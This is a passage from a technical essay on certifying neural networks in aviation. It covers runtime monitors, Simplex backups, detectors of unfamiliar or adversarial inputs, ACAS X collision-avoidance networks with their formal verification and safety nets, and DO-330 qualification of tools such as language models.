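### How fog changes the failure rate

It is tempting to argue for a DNN monitor with numbers instead. Suppose records show that a controller fails once in 100,000 hours, and tests show that its monitor misses 1 per cent of failures. (A software level can't supply either figure.) If the monitor is equally likely to miss a failure in all conditions, undetected failures occur at a rate of

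10⁻⁵ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 1 in 10 million hours.

This just meets the target for a hazardous failure condition. But suppose the controller and the monitor both use cameras. A tenth of the controller's failures happen in fog, and there the monitor misses half of them. The rate becomes

10⁻⁵ × (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 5.9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 5.9 in 10 million hours.

The system now misses the target almost sixfold, and about 85 per cent of the undetected failures happen in fog.

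Tests can easily fail to reveal this. Suppose the aircraft spends 1 per cent of its flying time in fog, and testers trigger artificial controller failures at random moments of ordinary flying. They will find that the monitor misses about 1.5 per cent of these failures. The true figure is 5.9 per cent, because fog also makes the controller more likely to fail.

| Share of controller failures that happen in fog | Share of all failures that the monitor misses | Undetected failures per 10 million hours |
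|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1 |
| 1% (fog has no effect on the controller) | 1.5% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 5.9% | 5.9 |
| 50% | 25.5% | 25.5 |

The problem is not limited to cameras. Littlewood and Rushby explain that some situations are harder than others for any design, so if one component fails, the situation is probably a hard one and the other component is more likely to fail too. Experiments have confirmed that separately written programs do not fail independently.

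They found that assessors can legitimately multiply the controller's failure rate by the probability that the monitor is imperfect, meaning that it contains any fault that could ever make it miss a failure, rather than by the share of failures it misses. A monitor either contains such a fault or doesn't, regardless of the weather, so knowing that it does doesn't help an assessor predict when the controller will fail. If the controller fails once in 100,000 hours and assessors put the chance of an imperfect monitor at 1 in 1,000, the rate of undetected failures is at most 10⁻⁸ per hour, plus an allowance for shared parts such as sensors. This bound is cautious because it assumes that an imperfect monitor misses every failure.

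The method works for a program so simple that engineers can plausibly prove it correct, but it gives a DNN no credit. A network that misses 1 per cent of failures in tests is certainly imperfect, so the bound is 10⁻⁵ per hour, the same as with no monitor. This greatly understates the DNN's value in the fog example, where it catches 94 per cent of failures. To claim that value, the developer would have to run enough independent tests to measure the miss rate in each condition that matters, and know how often the controller fails in each.

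### Alarms at the wrong moment

A DNN monitor that can disconnect a faulty controller can also disconnect a healthy one by mistake. If it does so once in 10,000 hours, and the controller fails once in 100,000 hours, there will be ten needless disconnections for every real failure. Even that rate allows only one false alarm in 360 million decisions if the monitor makes ten decisions a second. In this example, the monitor does more harm than good if more than about one in ten needless disconnections is as damaging as an undetected failure.

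Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a safeguard often needs stronger evidence against false alarms, which can happen at any time, than against missed failures. They suggest that a 1 in 1,000 chance of imperfection may be good enough for missed failures. For false alarms, the chance might have to be as low as 1 in a million, unless the consequences are mild or tests have shown false alarms to be rare.

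In one of their cases, a monitor worked as specified and still endangered an aircraft. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. The monitor was designed to treat any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible and therefore as evidence of a failed data connection. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered an automatic reset, and the pilots' main instrument displays went blank for a while.

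Suppressing alarms can also be dangerous. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London had to divert to Amsterdam after the tanks feeding two of its engines ran dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A backup system should have produced a low-fuel warning, but the displays would show it only if both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms.

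After Flight 903, engineers could at least find the 40-degree limit, debate it and change it. A DNN monitor might behave as if it had a similar limit, but that limit would be spread across its weights, and engineers might not discover it until the monitor acted during a stall.

### Simplex: a simple backup for a complicated controller

In the second design, safeguards surround the network. Engineers devised the Simplex architecture so that they could use an experimental controller safely. This sophisticated controller normally operates the system, while a conventional monitor watches and can switch to a simple, well-understood backup. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes a version in which the sophisticated controller is a neural network and the backup is less capable but highly assured.

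The monitor has to check whether the backup could still keep the aircraft safe if it took over, not whether the network's decisions are good. It must therefore switch to the backup before any command from the network could take the aircraft beyond the point where the backup can recover, because waiting until the aircraft breaks a safety limit is too late.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the example of an uncrewed aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a block of airspace, or geofence. An ordinary navigation system can check its position, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back. Suppose the aircraft flies straight at the boundary at 30 metres per second and the backup turns it away at a bank angle of 30 degrees. The monitor has to allow for:

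- 2 seconds before the turn begins: 2 × 30 = 60 metres
- the radius of the turn: 30² / (9.81 × tan 30°) ≈ 159 metres
- error in the measured position: 10 metres

It must therefore hand over at least 229 metres before the boundary. A wind of 10 metres per second towards the boundary raises this to about 341 metres, because the aircraft covers more ground before the turn and drifts during it. The two seconds must include the interval between checks, the switch, and the time to roll out of any bank the network left the aircraft in.

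The backup has to work from every position and attitude in which it might take over. It doesn't have to finish the mission. At first it can circle inside the boundary, but something has to land the aircraft before it runs out of fuel.

The safety margin reduces the airspace in which the network can fly. If the block of airspace is one kilometre wide and the monitor uses a fixed margin of 341 metres on each side, the network has only the middle 318 metres. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes the extreme case, in which a monitor raises a warning at every input and so makes the network safe but useless.

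ASTM International, an American standards body, turned this approach into a standard, F3269, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The 2017 edition describes methods to "safely bound flight behavior" of uncrewed aircraft that contain "complex functions". Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) treats a learned component as one of these functions and the monitor as the means of detecting and preventing unintended behaviour. The aim is for the FAA to accept the monitor and the surrounding design, so that a company can keep improving the complex function without having the whole vehicle recertified. This would suit networks that developers often retrain.

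### When the network can go unassessed

Nobody needs to assess the steering network for the danger of leaving the geofence, because the navigation system can check the aircraft's position regardless of how the network set the course. The backup can always turn the aircraft back in time. But the geofence doesn't prevent collisions with other aircraft inside it, so that hazard needs either its own monitor or evidence about the network.

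The monitor must also keep working whatever the network does. If both run on one computer, the network could take up all the processor's time or overwrite the monitor's memory. They must therefore be kept separate, and DO-178B requires any software that separates components to meet the highest software level among them.

Under existing guidance for airliners, a good monitor can reduce the evidence a network needs, but often doesn't remove the need for it. In DO-178B, the monitor lowers the network's level to the one that matches the loss of its function. If that loss has a minor effect, the network is at level D, where 26 objectives still apply. In the ARP4754 arrangement that Littlewood and Rushby report, the channel under a level A monitor stays at level C.

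A monitor works best where an answer is hard to find but easy to check. A network might search thousands of routes around mountains and bad weather, and a short program could confirm that the chosen one clears every peak on the map. Perception tasks rarely allow such a check. When the runway camera's network reports that the runway is clear, the monitor would have to analyze the runway image itself to check this, and no conventional program does that well.

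Partial checks exist. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) mentions comparing distances measured by a laser scanner with those from a pair of cameras. A radar might also confirm that something solid is on the runway without recognising it as a truck. Each check covers only what its sensor can detect, so if a radar misses plastic barriers, the network is the only protection against them.

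Simplex is also poorly suited to functions that are dangerous to lose. The four aviation authorities note that flight controls can cause a catastrophe either by malfunctioning or by ceasing to work, and warn against reducing one risk by increasing the other. Suppose a network is landing an aircraft in thick fog and the monitor disconnects it 20 metres above the ground. If the backup can reliably climb away, the disconnection may be tolerable. If the aircraft has too little fuel for another attempt, the backup has to land in the same fog, and if a simple, assured system could do that, there would be little need for the network.

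### The case for assured guards

Bloomfield and Rushby give the most developed argument for surrounding networks with conventional safeguards, which they call guards. If a system has run for some time without failing, that record alone gives only even odds that it will run as long again without failing. If engineers also have good reasons to be 95 per cent confident that the system contains no dangerous faults, the same record can support about ten times as many future hours. Those reasons come from understanding how the system works, and engineers don't understand neural networks in this way, so the tenfold gain may not apply to them. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want safety to depend on components that people do understand, with as little trust as possible in the network.

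In their terms, a system is "assuredly guarded" only if the guard uses no AI, either to perceive its surroundings or to decide what to do. They compare several designs, mainly for self-driving cars:

| Design | Assessment by Bloomfield and Rushby |
|---|---|
| AI perceives and acts, with no guard | Unassured |
| A conventional guard checks actions against the AI's picture of the surroundings | Cannot be assured, because the picture may be wrong |
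| The same, but two different AI systems build the picture together | Weakly assured |
| A conventional backup guard with its own simple sensing | Assured, but may act crudely or too often |
| The weakly assured design plus the backup guard | Assured by the backup, which has to act less often |

In the second row, the guard may have no software faults and still approve driving through a pedestrian the AI has not detected. Bloomfield and Rushby also describe a case in which the sensors did detect the pedestrian. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a woman walking with a bicycle. Its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software then classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle, something else or unknown. Because the label kept changing, the software never correctly predicted her path. A guard that braked for any solid object in the way, without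 trying to identify it, might have done better.

These guards have problems too. Tests by the American Automobile Association found that current emergency braking systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. A guard may also brake hard for a cardboard box. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that engineers have to choose between guards that they can assure but that may intervene unacceptably, and more refined guards that rely on AI and that nobody knows how to assure. They are also cautious about using two different AI systems, and call it "naive" to multiply the systems' failure rates.

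Their preferred solution borrows from nuclear power stations, where one system runs the plant, a second limits it when it strays from normal operation, and a third shuts it down. In a car, the first two could use AI and the third would be a conventional emergency guard. They suggest several such guards, each suited to a particular setting, such as slow traffic or a motorway, with a simple assured detector to choose between them. The AI layers would then only need to be good enough to keep emergency interventions rare, not to guarantee safety.

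This seems right for a nuclear plant, where an unnecessary shutdown is expensive but usually safe. It is less convincing for a car. If one in 10,000 emergency stops on a motorway causes a serious collision, and the AI layers keep interventions down to one in 1,000 hours, the guard itself causes a serious collision every 10 million hours. If the AI layers perform ten times worse than expected, it causes one every million hours. The safety of the whole car then depends on how well the AI works, a dependence the guard was meant to avoid. The design is strongest where the emergency action is harmless, as it is for the geofenced aircraft with plenty of fuel and room to turn.

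### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Where no conventional check of a network's output exists, engineers can try to check its input instead. If a picture differs greatly from the training pictures, the network's output deserves less trust, and a detector could mark that output invalid. The simplest detectors check whether each reading is within an allowed range, as the helicopter weight estimator does. Others, according to the 2021 white paper, measure how far the data in service have moved from the training data and raise an alert beyond some threshold.

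The difficulty is choosing the threshold. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) notes that in naive detectors the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs often overlap considerably. As an invented example, suppose both sets of scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for familiar pictures and 2 for unfamiliar ones. A threshold that rejects 5 per cent of familiar pictures would miss 36 per cent of unfamiliar ones. To miss only 1 per cent, the detector would have to reject 63 per cent of familiar pictures.

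Another approach is to estimate the network's uncertainty, for instance by running several versions and checking whether they agree. *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues, 2020) reviews a benchmark by other researchers that compared four such methods with the network's ordinary output scores. The worst outcome for safety is a wrong answer that the method rates as certain. All four methods did better than the ordinary scores, but none was best overall. The more cautious methods rejected more wrong answers but also more right ones.

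Forsberg and colleagues, some of whom work for the aircraft maker Saab, propose surrounding a DNN with several monitors, each designed to detect a different kind of problem. They also describe a small network that detects when a hardware glitch has corrupted a larger one, with impressive results on road signs. Because the detector is small, engineers could run three copies and use a majority vote. This protects against a glitch in one copy but not against a mistake in training, since all three copies have the same weights. They conclude that designing the monitors for a real safety-critical system would be "extremely difficult".

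Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not catch every error, because networks also get familiar inputs wrong. The toy network misses a large grey truck even if its training pictures included hundreds of grey trucks. If the system relies on the detector to prevent a serious failure, the detector is a safety monitor and must meet the corresponding safety level. A detector that is itself a neural network has the same difficulty meeting that level as the network it monitors.

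### Certifying one output at a time

Katz, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *DEM*, suggest certifying a network's outputs one by one instead of certifying the whole network. They aim to catch adversarial inputs, which are pictures with changes too small for a person to notice that make a network give the wrong answer. DEM, short for "DNN Enable Monitor", makes 1,000 copies of each picture with slight random changes and counts how often the network gives the same answer as for the original. A correct answer usually stays the same under such changes, while an answer caused by an adversarial input tends to change. If the count is above a threshold, DEM certifies the answer. Otherwise it flags the answer for a human expert. Engineers use examples to set the size of the changes and the threshold beforehand, separately for each class of object.

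The team tested DEM on two image classifiers, ResNet and VGG16, with small everyday pictures in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. They compared it with an older detector, LID, which looks at the values inside the network. The ranges show the best and worst classes:

| Detector and network | Adversarial pictures missed | Correctly classified pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DEM, ResNet | 1–12% | 1–49% |
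| DEM, VGG16 | 3–14% | 9–50% |
| LID, ResNet | 43–57% | 16–26% |
| LID, VGG16 | 44–70% | 8–16% |

DEM misses far fewer adversarial pictures than LID, but it usually raises more needless flags. On ResNet, it missed about 7 per cent of adversarial pictures overall and flagged about 26 per cent of the pictures the network had classified correctly. A runway camera that took ten pictures a second and had the same rate of needless flags would send its human expert two or three needless queries every second, too many for a pilot to handle on approach.

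A more basic limitation is that the team removed every picture that the networks misclassified without any tampering. ResNet gets almost 12 per cent of ordinary pictures wrong, and the experiment does not show how many of those errors DEM would catch. It may well miss errors that persist when the input changes slightly. The toy network gives the grey truck (0.6, 1.0) a score of 0.45, so the alert does not sound. If DEM changes each input by up to 0.05 in either direction, the score never reaches 0.5. The network gives the same wrong answer for all 1,000 copies, so DEM certifies it.

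The chance that a certified answer is wrong also depends on how common adversarial pictures are. Using the overall ResNet figures and ignoring ordinary errors, about one certified answer in 10,000 is wrong if one picture in 1,000 is adversarial, and about one in 90 is wrong if one picture in ten is adversarial. DEM's count is the same in either case, so it cannot by itself give the probability that a particular answer is wrong, although Katz and colleagues describe it as doing so. Their formula for precision in effect assumes that half of all pictures are adversarial.

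Certifying outputs is still reasonable. A factory can use an unreliable machine if an inspector checks every part and finds the defects that matter, though the inspections don't make the machine more reliable. Similarly, DEM's approval of an output doesn't certify the network. At most, it supports the claim that the combined system acts only on answers that have passed a check with known strengths and gaps, and that claim has to rest on evidence about DEM.

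Katz and colleagues hope the approach might one day satisfy level A. They accept that their results as a whole do not meet aerospace standards, but consider the detection rates for some classes high enough. DEM did best on frogs, catching 99 per cent of 452 adversarial pictures aimed at ResNet. A detector that misses one picture in 100 is a weak safeguard where failure could be catastrophic, and even a perfect score on 452 independent pictures would show only that DEM misses fewer than about one in 150.

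## Aircraft collision avoidance as a test case

ACAS X, the newest family of aircraft collision avoidance systems, keeps its decisions in large numerical tables, and researchers have trained neural networks to replace them. The tables provide a list of right answers, which nobody can write for every picture a runway camera might take. Without such a list, monitors and detectors can catch only some of the errors made by the camera's network. The safety function stays the same when a network replaces the tables, so the case shows how much of the assurance depends on the function and how much on the component that performs it.

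### How engineers compute the ACAS X tables

Large airliners carry TCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision may be less than a minute away. It projects both aircraft forward in straight lines and applies a long list of rules. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that TCAS gives many needless alerts in busy airspace, and that changing one rule can have effects that are hard to predict. Its successor is ACAS X. The ACAS Xa version advises airline pilots to climb or descend, while ACAS Xu is for uncrewed aircraft and can also advise turns.

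Engineers write a probabilistic model of an encounter, called a Markov decision process, instead of writing rules. The model lists the possible situations, the advisories, the probability that each advisory leads from one situation to another, and the penalties. For turn advisories, a situation consists of the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), its relative heading, both speeds, the previous advisory, and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. In the model, the intruder accelerates at random and the pilot responds after a random delay. The penalty is large for a collision and small for an alert or a change of direction.

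A computer then works backwards from the moment of collision, a method called dynamic programming. In an invented example, a collision carries a penalty of 1,000 points and an advisory carries a penalty of 10. One second before they meet, two aircraft at the same height will collide half the time if the crew does nothing, so the expected penalty is 500. A climb advisory cuts the chance of collision to 10 per cent, for an expected penalty of 10 + 100 = 110, so it is the better choice. One second earlier, the aircraft are in a situation that leads to this one only 5 per cent of the time and is otherwise harmless. Waiting has an expected penalty of 0.05 × 110 = 5.5, less than the 10 points for an immediate advisory, so the system should wait. The computer repeats this for millions of situations and stores the expected penalty of every advisory in each.

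In flight, the sensors give only an approximate position for the intruder. ACAS X therefore averages the stored costs over several likely positions and picks the advisory with the lowest average. It also combines the costs when there is more than one intruder, so it needs the cost of every advisory, not just the best advisory for each situation.

Engineers wrote the model behind ACAS X's tables and a computer solved it, without fitting the tables to examples of right answers. The FAA's roadmap describes ACAS X as using "weighted risk models developed through machine learning", which is misleading if readers take it to mean that the tables resemble a trained network. Developers did use machine learning in a broad sense for testing, when they fitted statistical models of aircraft encounters to nine months of American radar data and used them to generate simulations. They also tuned the system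 over 15 months, partly by automated optimisation. But ACAS X is not a precedent for approving a neural network, because an engineer can trace any cost in the tables back to the model's assumptions, as in the example above, and cannot do this for a network's weights.

### What the standards for ACAS X contain

RTCA and EUROCAE publish a minimum performance standard for each version. DO-385, published in 2018, covers ACAS Xa, and DO-386, published in 2020, covers ACAS Xu. Such standards set out a system's goals, operating environment, required performance and tests. Unusually, those for ACAS X also include the decision logic, as program code. Manufacturers implement this code and load the table that comes with it, rather than inventing their own way of choosing advisories. In an order, TSO-C219, the FAA tells manufacturers how to apply the ACAS Xa standard to their equipment.

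The committees therefore had a specific set of decisions to consider. For ACAS Xa, the evidence included large numbers of simulated encounters, 279 scripted encounters between real aircraft, and nine months of flying across the United States. The flights exposed problems that the developers then fixed.

None of this shows that ACAS Xa prevents every collision. The usual safety measure is the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. (A near mid-air collision means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.)

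### Replacing the table with neural networks

The ACAS Xu table for turns originally took up hundreds of gigabytes. Developers thinned it by a factor of 180, but it still had 120 million grid points with five costs at each, or more than 2 gigabytes. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, estimated that older avionics could hold about 120 megabytes. Certifying new hardware is slow and expensive, so the three researchers trained a neural network to reproduce the table.

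Their first network needed only 2.4 megabytes but took 50 times as long to give an answer. They then split the job among 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each has six hidden layers and about 11,000 weights. Together they take up about as much memory as the single network, and they run slightly faster than the table. The simulations gave these results:

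| Version | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters in which the advised turn reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Original table | 1.55 | 0.7% |
| One large network | 1.27 | 0.7% |
| Updated table | 1.47 | 2.7% |
| 45 networks, first attempt | 1.85 | 4.8% |
| 45 networks, after improved training | 1.45 | 3.1% |

The first two rows are based on 1.5 million encounters and the others on 10 million. On average, the final networks look about as safe as the updated table, since a difference of 0.02 per 10,000 could easily be due to chance.

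Despite the similar averages, the single large network chose a different advisory from the table at 2 per cent of the grid points, or about 2.4 million of them. Agreement was worse for turns, where it mattered more. When the table called for a particular turn, a network trained in the same way gave that turn only 90 to 94 per cent of the time. Some of these differences may be improvements. In two example simulated encounters, the networks avoided a near mid-air collision that the table did not, perhaps because their outputs vary more smoothly between grid points.

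DO-386 specifies the collision avoidance function and supplies logic for performing it, but it does not assess the networks that replace a central part of that logic. A developer could still run the standard's performance tests on the networks, but good results would show only that they perform well in the encounters tested.

### Proving that a network obeys a rule

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a program that can prove that a network follows a stated rule for every input in a range, including inputs between grid points. The program searches for a counterexample, an input for which the network breaks the rule. If it shows that none exists, the rule holds throughout the range.

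The toy runway network is small enough to do this by hand. The rule to prove is that the alert sounds for every patch with a contrast x₁ of at least 0.8 and a size x₂ of at least 0.3. In this range the first hidden sum is always positive, so h₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. The second hidden sum may be positive or negative, which gives two cases:

- If it is positive, z = 3x₁ − 2, which is at least 0.4.
- If it is negative or zero, h₂ = 0 and z = 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2, which is at least 0.2.

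The alert sounds whenever z is above zero, so the rule holds for all such patches. Each "maximum with zero" can double the number of cases, and each of the 45 networks in the Reluplex study has 300 of them, so a network can have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. Reluplex reduces this number by delaying each split for as long as possible and using results for some nodes to rule out cases for others. Splitting about a tenth of the nodes was often enough.

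Katz, Barrett and colleagues tried ten properties on these prototype networks:

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No "clear of conflict" for an approaching intruder straight ahead | 42 | Proved |
| The same for a slower intruder flying away | 42 | Proved |
| "Clear of conflict" scores within a set limit for a distant, much slower intruder | 45 | Proved for 41; timed out for 4 |
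| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst option for such an intruder | 36 | Proved for 1; false for 35 |
| The expected advisory in a particular region (four properties) | 1 each | Proved |
| No strong turn when vertical separation is large | 1 | Timed out |
| After "weak left", only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" in a region with large vertical separation | 1 | False |

The last result revealed a real disagreement with the table, which the team planned to correct by retraining. The team later decided that the 35 failures were acceptable because the networks are biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so the mistake was in the property rather than the networks.

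The property in the first row is that the network never reports that all is clear when an intruder is straight ahead and coming towards the aircraft. Its exact definition covers intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction. The aircraft must be flying at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more. At these speeds they will meet in less than a second. Even the strongest turn, at 3 degrees per second, would move the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time. Although a violation would be alarming, a network that satisfies the property may still have warned far too late.

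(Reluplex also uses rounded arithmetic for speed. The team added checks to keep the errors small but does not guarantee that rounding never affects a result.)

### From single advisories to whole encounters

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call such properties "only sanity checks". Each property covers one advisory at one moment, but avoiding a collision takes a series of advisories while both aircraft keep moving. Julian and Kochenderfer instead calculated every position the aircraft could reach during an encounter, and used this to prove that networks for two simplified systems they had released publicly, HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, were safe. The proofs assume limits on how sharply the aircraft turn or accelerate, and HorizontalCAS fixes both aircraft's speeds.

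The prototype ACAS Xu networks did much worse when Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed whole encounters at all permitted speeds. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed every advisory instantly, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. Even under these favourable assumptions, they found near mid-air collisions, usually within a minute of computing time. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turned it back.

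Bak and Tran then proved the safety of a restricted version that rounds its inputs and applies only when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They found another collision at 964 feet per second when using the original networks.

Random testing would easily miss many of these failures. For aircraft that stayed at the same height, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced about 17 near mid-air collisions on average. When their vertical separation was changing, the average was 0.07, so most tests of that size would have produced none.

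The compression may not have caused these failures, because Bak and Tran analysed only the networks and the original table may fail in some of the same encounters. Requiring that no collision ever be possible would also be unreasonable, since an aircraft may be unable to escape a fast intruder that keeps turning towards it. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) notes that a worst-case analysis can classify a system as unsafe because of a very unlikely manoeuvre. That objection is weaker here because the intruder flew straight.

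Researchers have continued to improve verifiers. *MUC-G4* (2025) still uses the 45 networks as a benchmark, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. Faster verifiers can check more properties on larger networks, but engineers still have to decide which properties would together ensure safe collision avoidance.

### Safety nets

Comparing a network with the whole table avoids that decision. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues did this for HorizontalCAS (HCAS) and VerticalCAS (VCAS) in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (August 2026). They trained the networks on every grid point because the aim was to memorise the table. They then ran each network at every grid point and stored the correct advisory wherever the network's answer was wrong. In flight, the system would round the situation to the nearest grid point and use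 the stored advisory for that point if there was one. Otherwise, it would use the network's advisory.

| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

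The combined system of network and stored exceptions matches the table at every grid point. Even a very poor network would achieve this with a larger store of exceptions, so the guarantee comes from the exhaustive comparison rather than the quality of the network. This guarantee is much stronger than one based on a list of properties because it covers the whole table. Christensen and colleagues argue that it satisfies several of EASA's learning assurance objectives, including the numerical bound on generalisation. Their argument is convincing at the grid points because the remaining error there is zero.

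The guarantee is weaker between grid points. Neighbouring directions in HCAS are 9 degrees apart, and the comparison does not show that the advisory for one grid point is safe for an aircraft 4 degrees away. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier safety net for ACAS Xu that used formal verifiers to check whole regions instead of single points, but only for fixed speeds and aircraft that had already lost vertical separation.

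The new safety nets also discard most of the information in the table, keeping only the best advisory for each situation. ACAS X needs the costs of all advisories to allow for uncertain positions and several intruders. Christensen and colleagues are right that this makes no difference when there is one intruder and the situation is known to be exactly at a grid point, but real aircraft rarely have such exact information.

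The memory savings are less impressive than they look. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4,096 MiB needed for ACAS X, but HCAS and VCAS are much smaller problems. A plain list with one byte per grid point would hold every HCAS advisory in about 2 MiB and every VCAS advisory in about 35 MiB. Both lists are smaller than the safety nets and need no neural network. Denser storage could shrink the VCAS safety net to an estimated 20 MiB, but a plain list can also be stored more densely.

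A network might be justified at full scale. HCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, whereas DO-386 covers speeds up to 600 knots, about five times as fast. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a full ACAS Xu grid would have about 1.2 billion points, compared with 53,792 for each HCAS network. They present their results as a demonstration of the method and do not claim to know how large a production version would be.

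Safety nets suit functions such as collision avoidance tables, for which engineers already know the right answer for every input and can reasonably divide the inputs into a finite grid. Neither condition holds for the runway camera. Even an image of 128 pixels, each either black or white, has more than 10³⁸ possible versions, which is far too many for such a grid.

### Which assurance claims the evidence supports

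The ACAS Xa table has the strongest case for assurance because its logic is in a published standard and the developers tested that logic in simulation and in flight. Each manufacturer must still show that its own equipment implements the standard correctly.

The compressed ACAS Xu networks perform a safety function and do well on average in simulations, but the evidence does not support an assurance claim for them. A developer would have to show either that the networks agree with an approved table wherever it matters or that they are acceptably safe in their own right. Showing that they are safe in their own right would require evidence about whole encounters across the full range of speeds, including an explanation of the collisions that Bak and Tran found.

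The evidence for safety nets supports a narrower claim, that the networks and stored exceptions together reproduce the HCAS and VCAS tables at every grid point. To support a claim about safe flight, developers would need to start from a validated full-size table, preserve its costs, show that rounding to the grid does no harm, and repeat the comparison on the aircraft's computer. Even then, the assurance would apply only to the combined system, because the networks alone would still give the wrong advisory at every stored exception.

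## When a network is a tool for safety analysis or verification

The program that compared the HorizontalCAS networks with their table does not run on the aircraft, but the whole guarantee depends on it. If it had skipped some grid points, wrong advisories could have reached an aircraft without anyone noticing. Engineers use many such tools, and some of the newest are neural networks, especially language models, which engineers can ask to list hazards, draw up a fault tree, write test cases, search incident reports or write a mathematical proof. A mistake in the output cannot hurt a passenger directly, but it does harm if somebody relies on the output and so misses a hazard or a bug in the system under study.

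### When a tool needs qualification

Tool qualification means showing that engineers can rely on a tool's output without checking it by other means. DO-178C specifies when a tool needs qualification, and a companion document, DO-330, specifies how to qualify it.

According to Rapita Systems, which sells software-testing tools, developers must qualify a tool if they use it to achieve a DO-178C objective without verifying its output. Suppose a language model writes the code for the conventional runway alert. The engineers don't need to qualify the model if they review and test that code as thoroughly as they would a colleague's, but they do if they skip the review because the model is usually right.

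LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* quotes DO-178C as requiring confidence "at least equivalent" to that of the process that the tool eliminates, reduces or automates. According to Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, the committee wanted to encourage automated tools because they can be more reliable than people at some kinds of analysis. Equivalence to the existing process is a fairly lenient standard for a neural network. If human reviewers miss one in ten violations of the coding rules and a network misses one in fifty, the developer has a good case for the network, but would have to measure both rates on similar code.

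### The three criteria, with a network as the tool

DO-178C assigns each tool a criterion based on the harm an error in the tool could do. This criterion and the level of the airborne software together determine the tool qualification level (TQL), which runs from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5.

| Criterion | Role of the tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its output becomes part of the airborne software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
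| 2 | It could fail to detect an error, and developers also use its result to drop or reduce some other step | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3 | It could fail to detect an error, but it replaces only the check that it performs | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The language model that writes the alert's code without review falls under criterion 1. The alert is level C, so the model needs TQL-3. A network that flags lines in the finished code that break the company's coding rules falls under criterion 3 and needs TQL-5 if the developer stops checking those rules by hand but changes nothing else. The network falls under criterion 2 if it also looks for sums that could overflow and the developer skips the tests with extreme values because of a clean report. Criterion 2 still requires TQL-5 at level C, but it requires TQL-4 at levels A and B.

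Pothon explains that criterion 2 tools are treated more strictly because DO-178C relies on several successive checks, and such a tool removes one of them. Suppose the code contains 100 errors, human reviewers find 90 per cent of them, and the tests find 80 per cent of the rest. Two errors remain. If a network that finds 95 per cent replaces the reviewers, one remains. If the developer also drops the tests because the network performs so well, five remain, even though the network finds more errors than the reviewers did.

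DO-330 is based on DO-178, and its upper levels require much the same work, including requirements, design, tests and structural coverage. Nobody can trace a network's weights to requirements, so a network that writes unreviewed flight code would have the same problem as a network on board. Even TQL-4 looks unachievable for a language model, because the developer must describe every function of the tool, and a language model has more uses than anyone could list. According to a topic paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software (FAS), developers of a tool at TQL-1 to TQL-4 must also qualify the tools they used to build it, unless someone verifies those tools' output. For a network, this would presumably include the training software.

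TQL-5 is more realistic. The user writes down only what the tool has to do for the project, and tests that it does this on the computers where engineers will use it. As with the level D sign reader, hardly anyone examines how the tool works internally. But a qualification applies to one version of a tool in one setting, and the company that hosts a language model may replace the model at any time. Users also have to explain how they ensure that the tool is deterministic, and many language models give different answers to the same question. A developer who can't reach TQL-4 may still qualify a checking tool at TQL-5 by keeping the tests or reviews that the tool would have replaced.

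### What it takes to check an output fully

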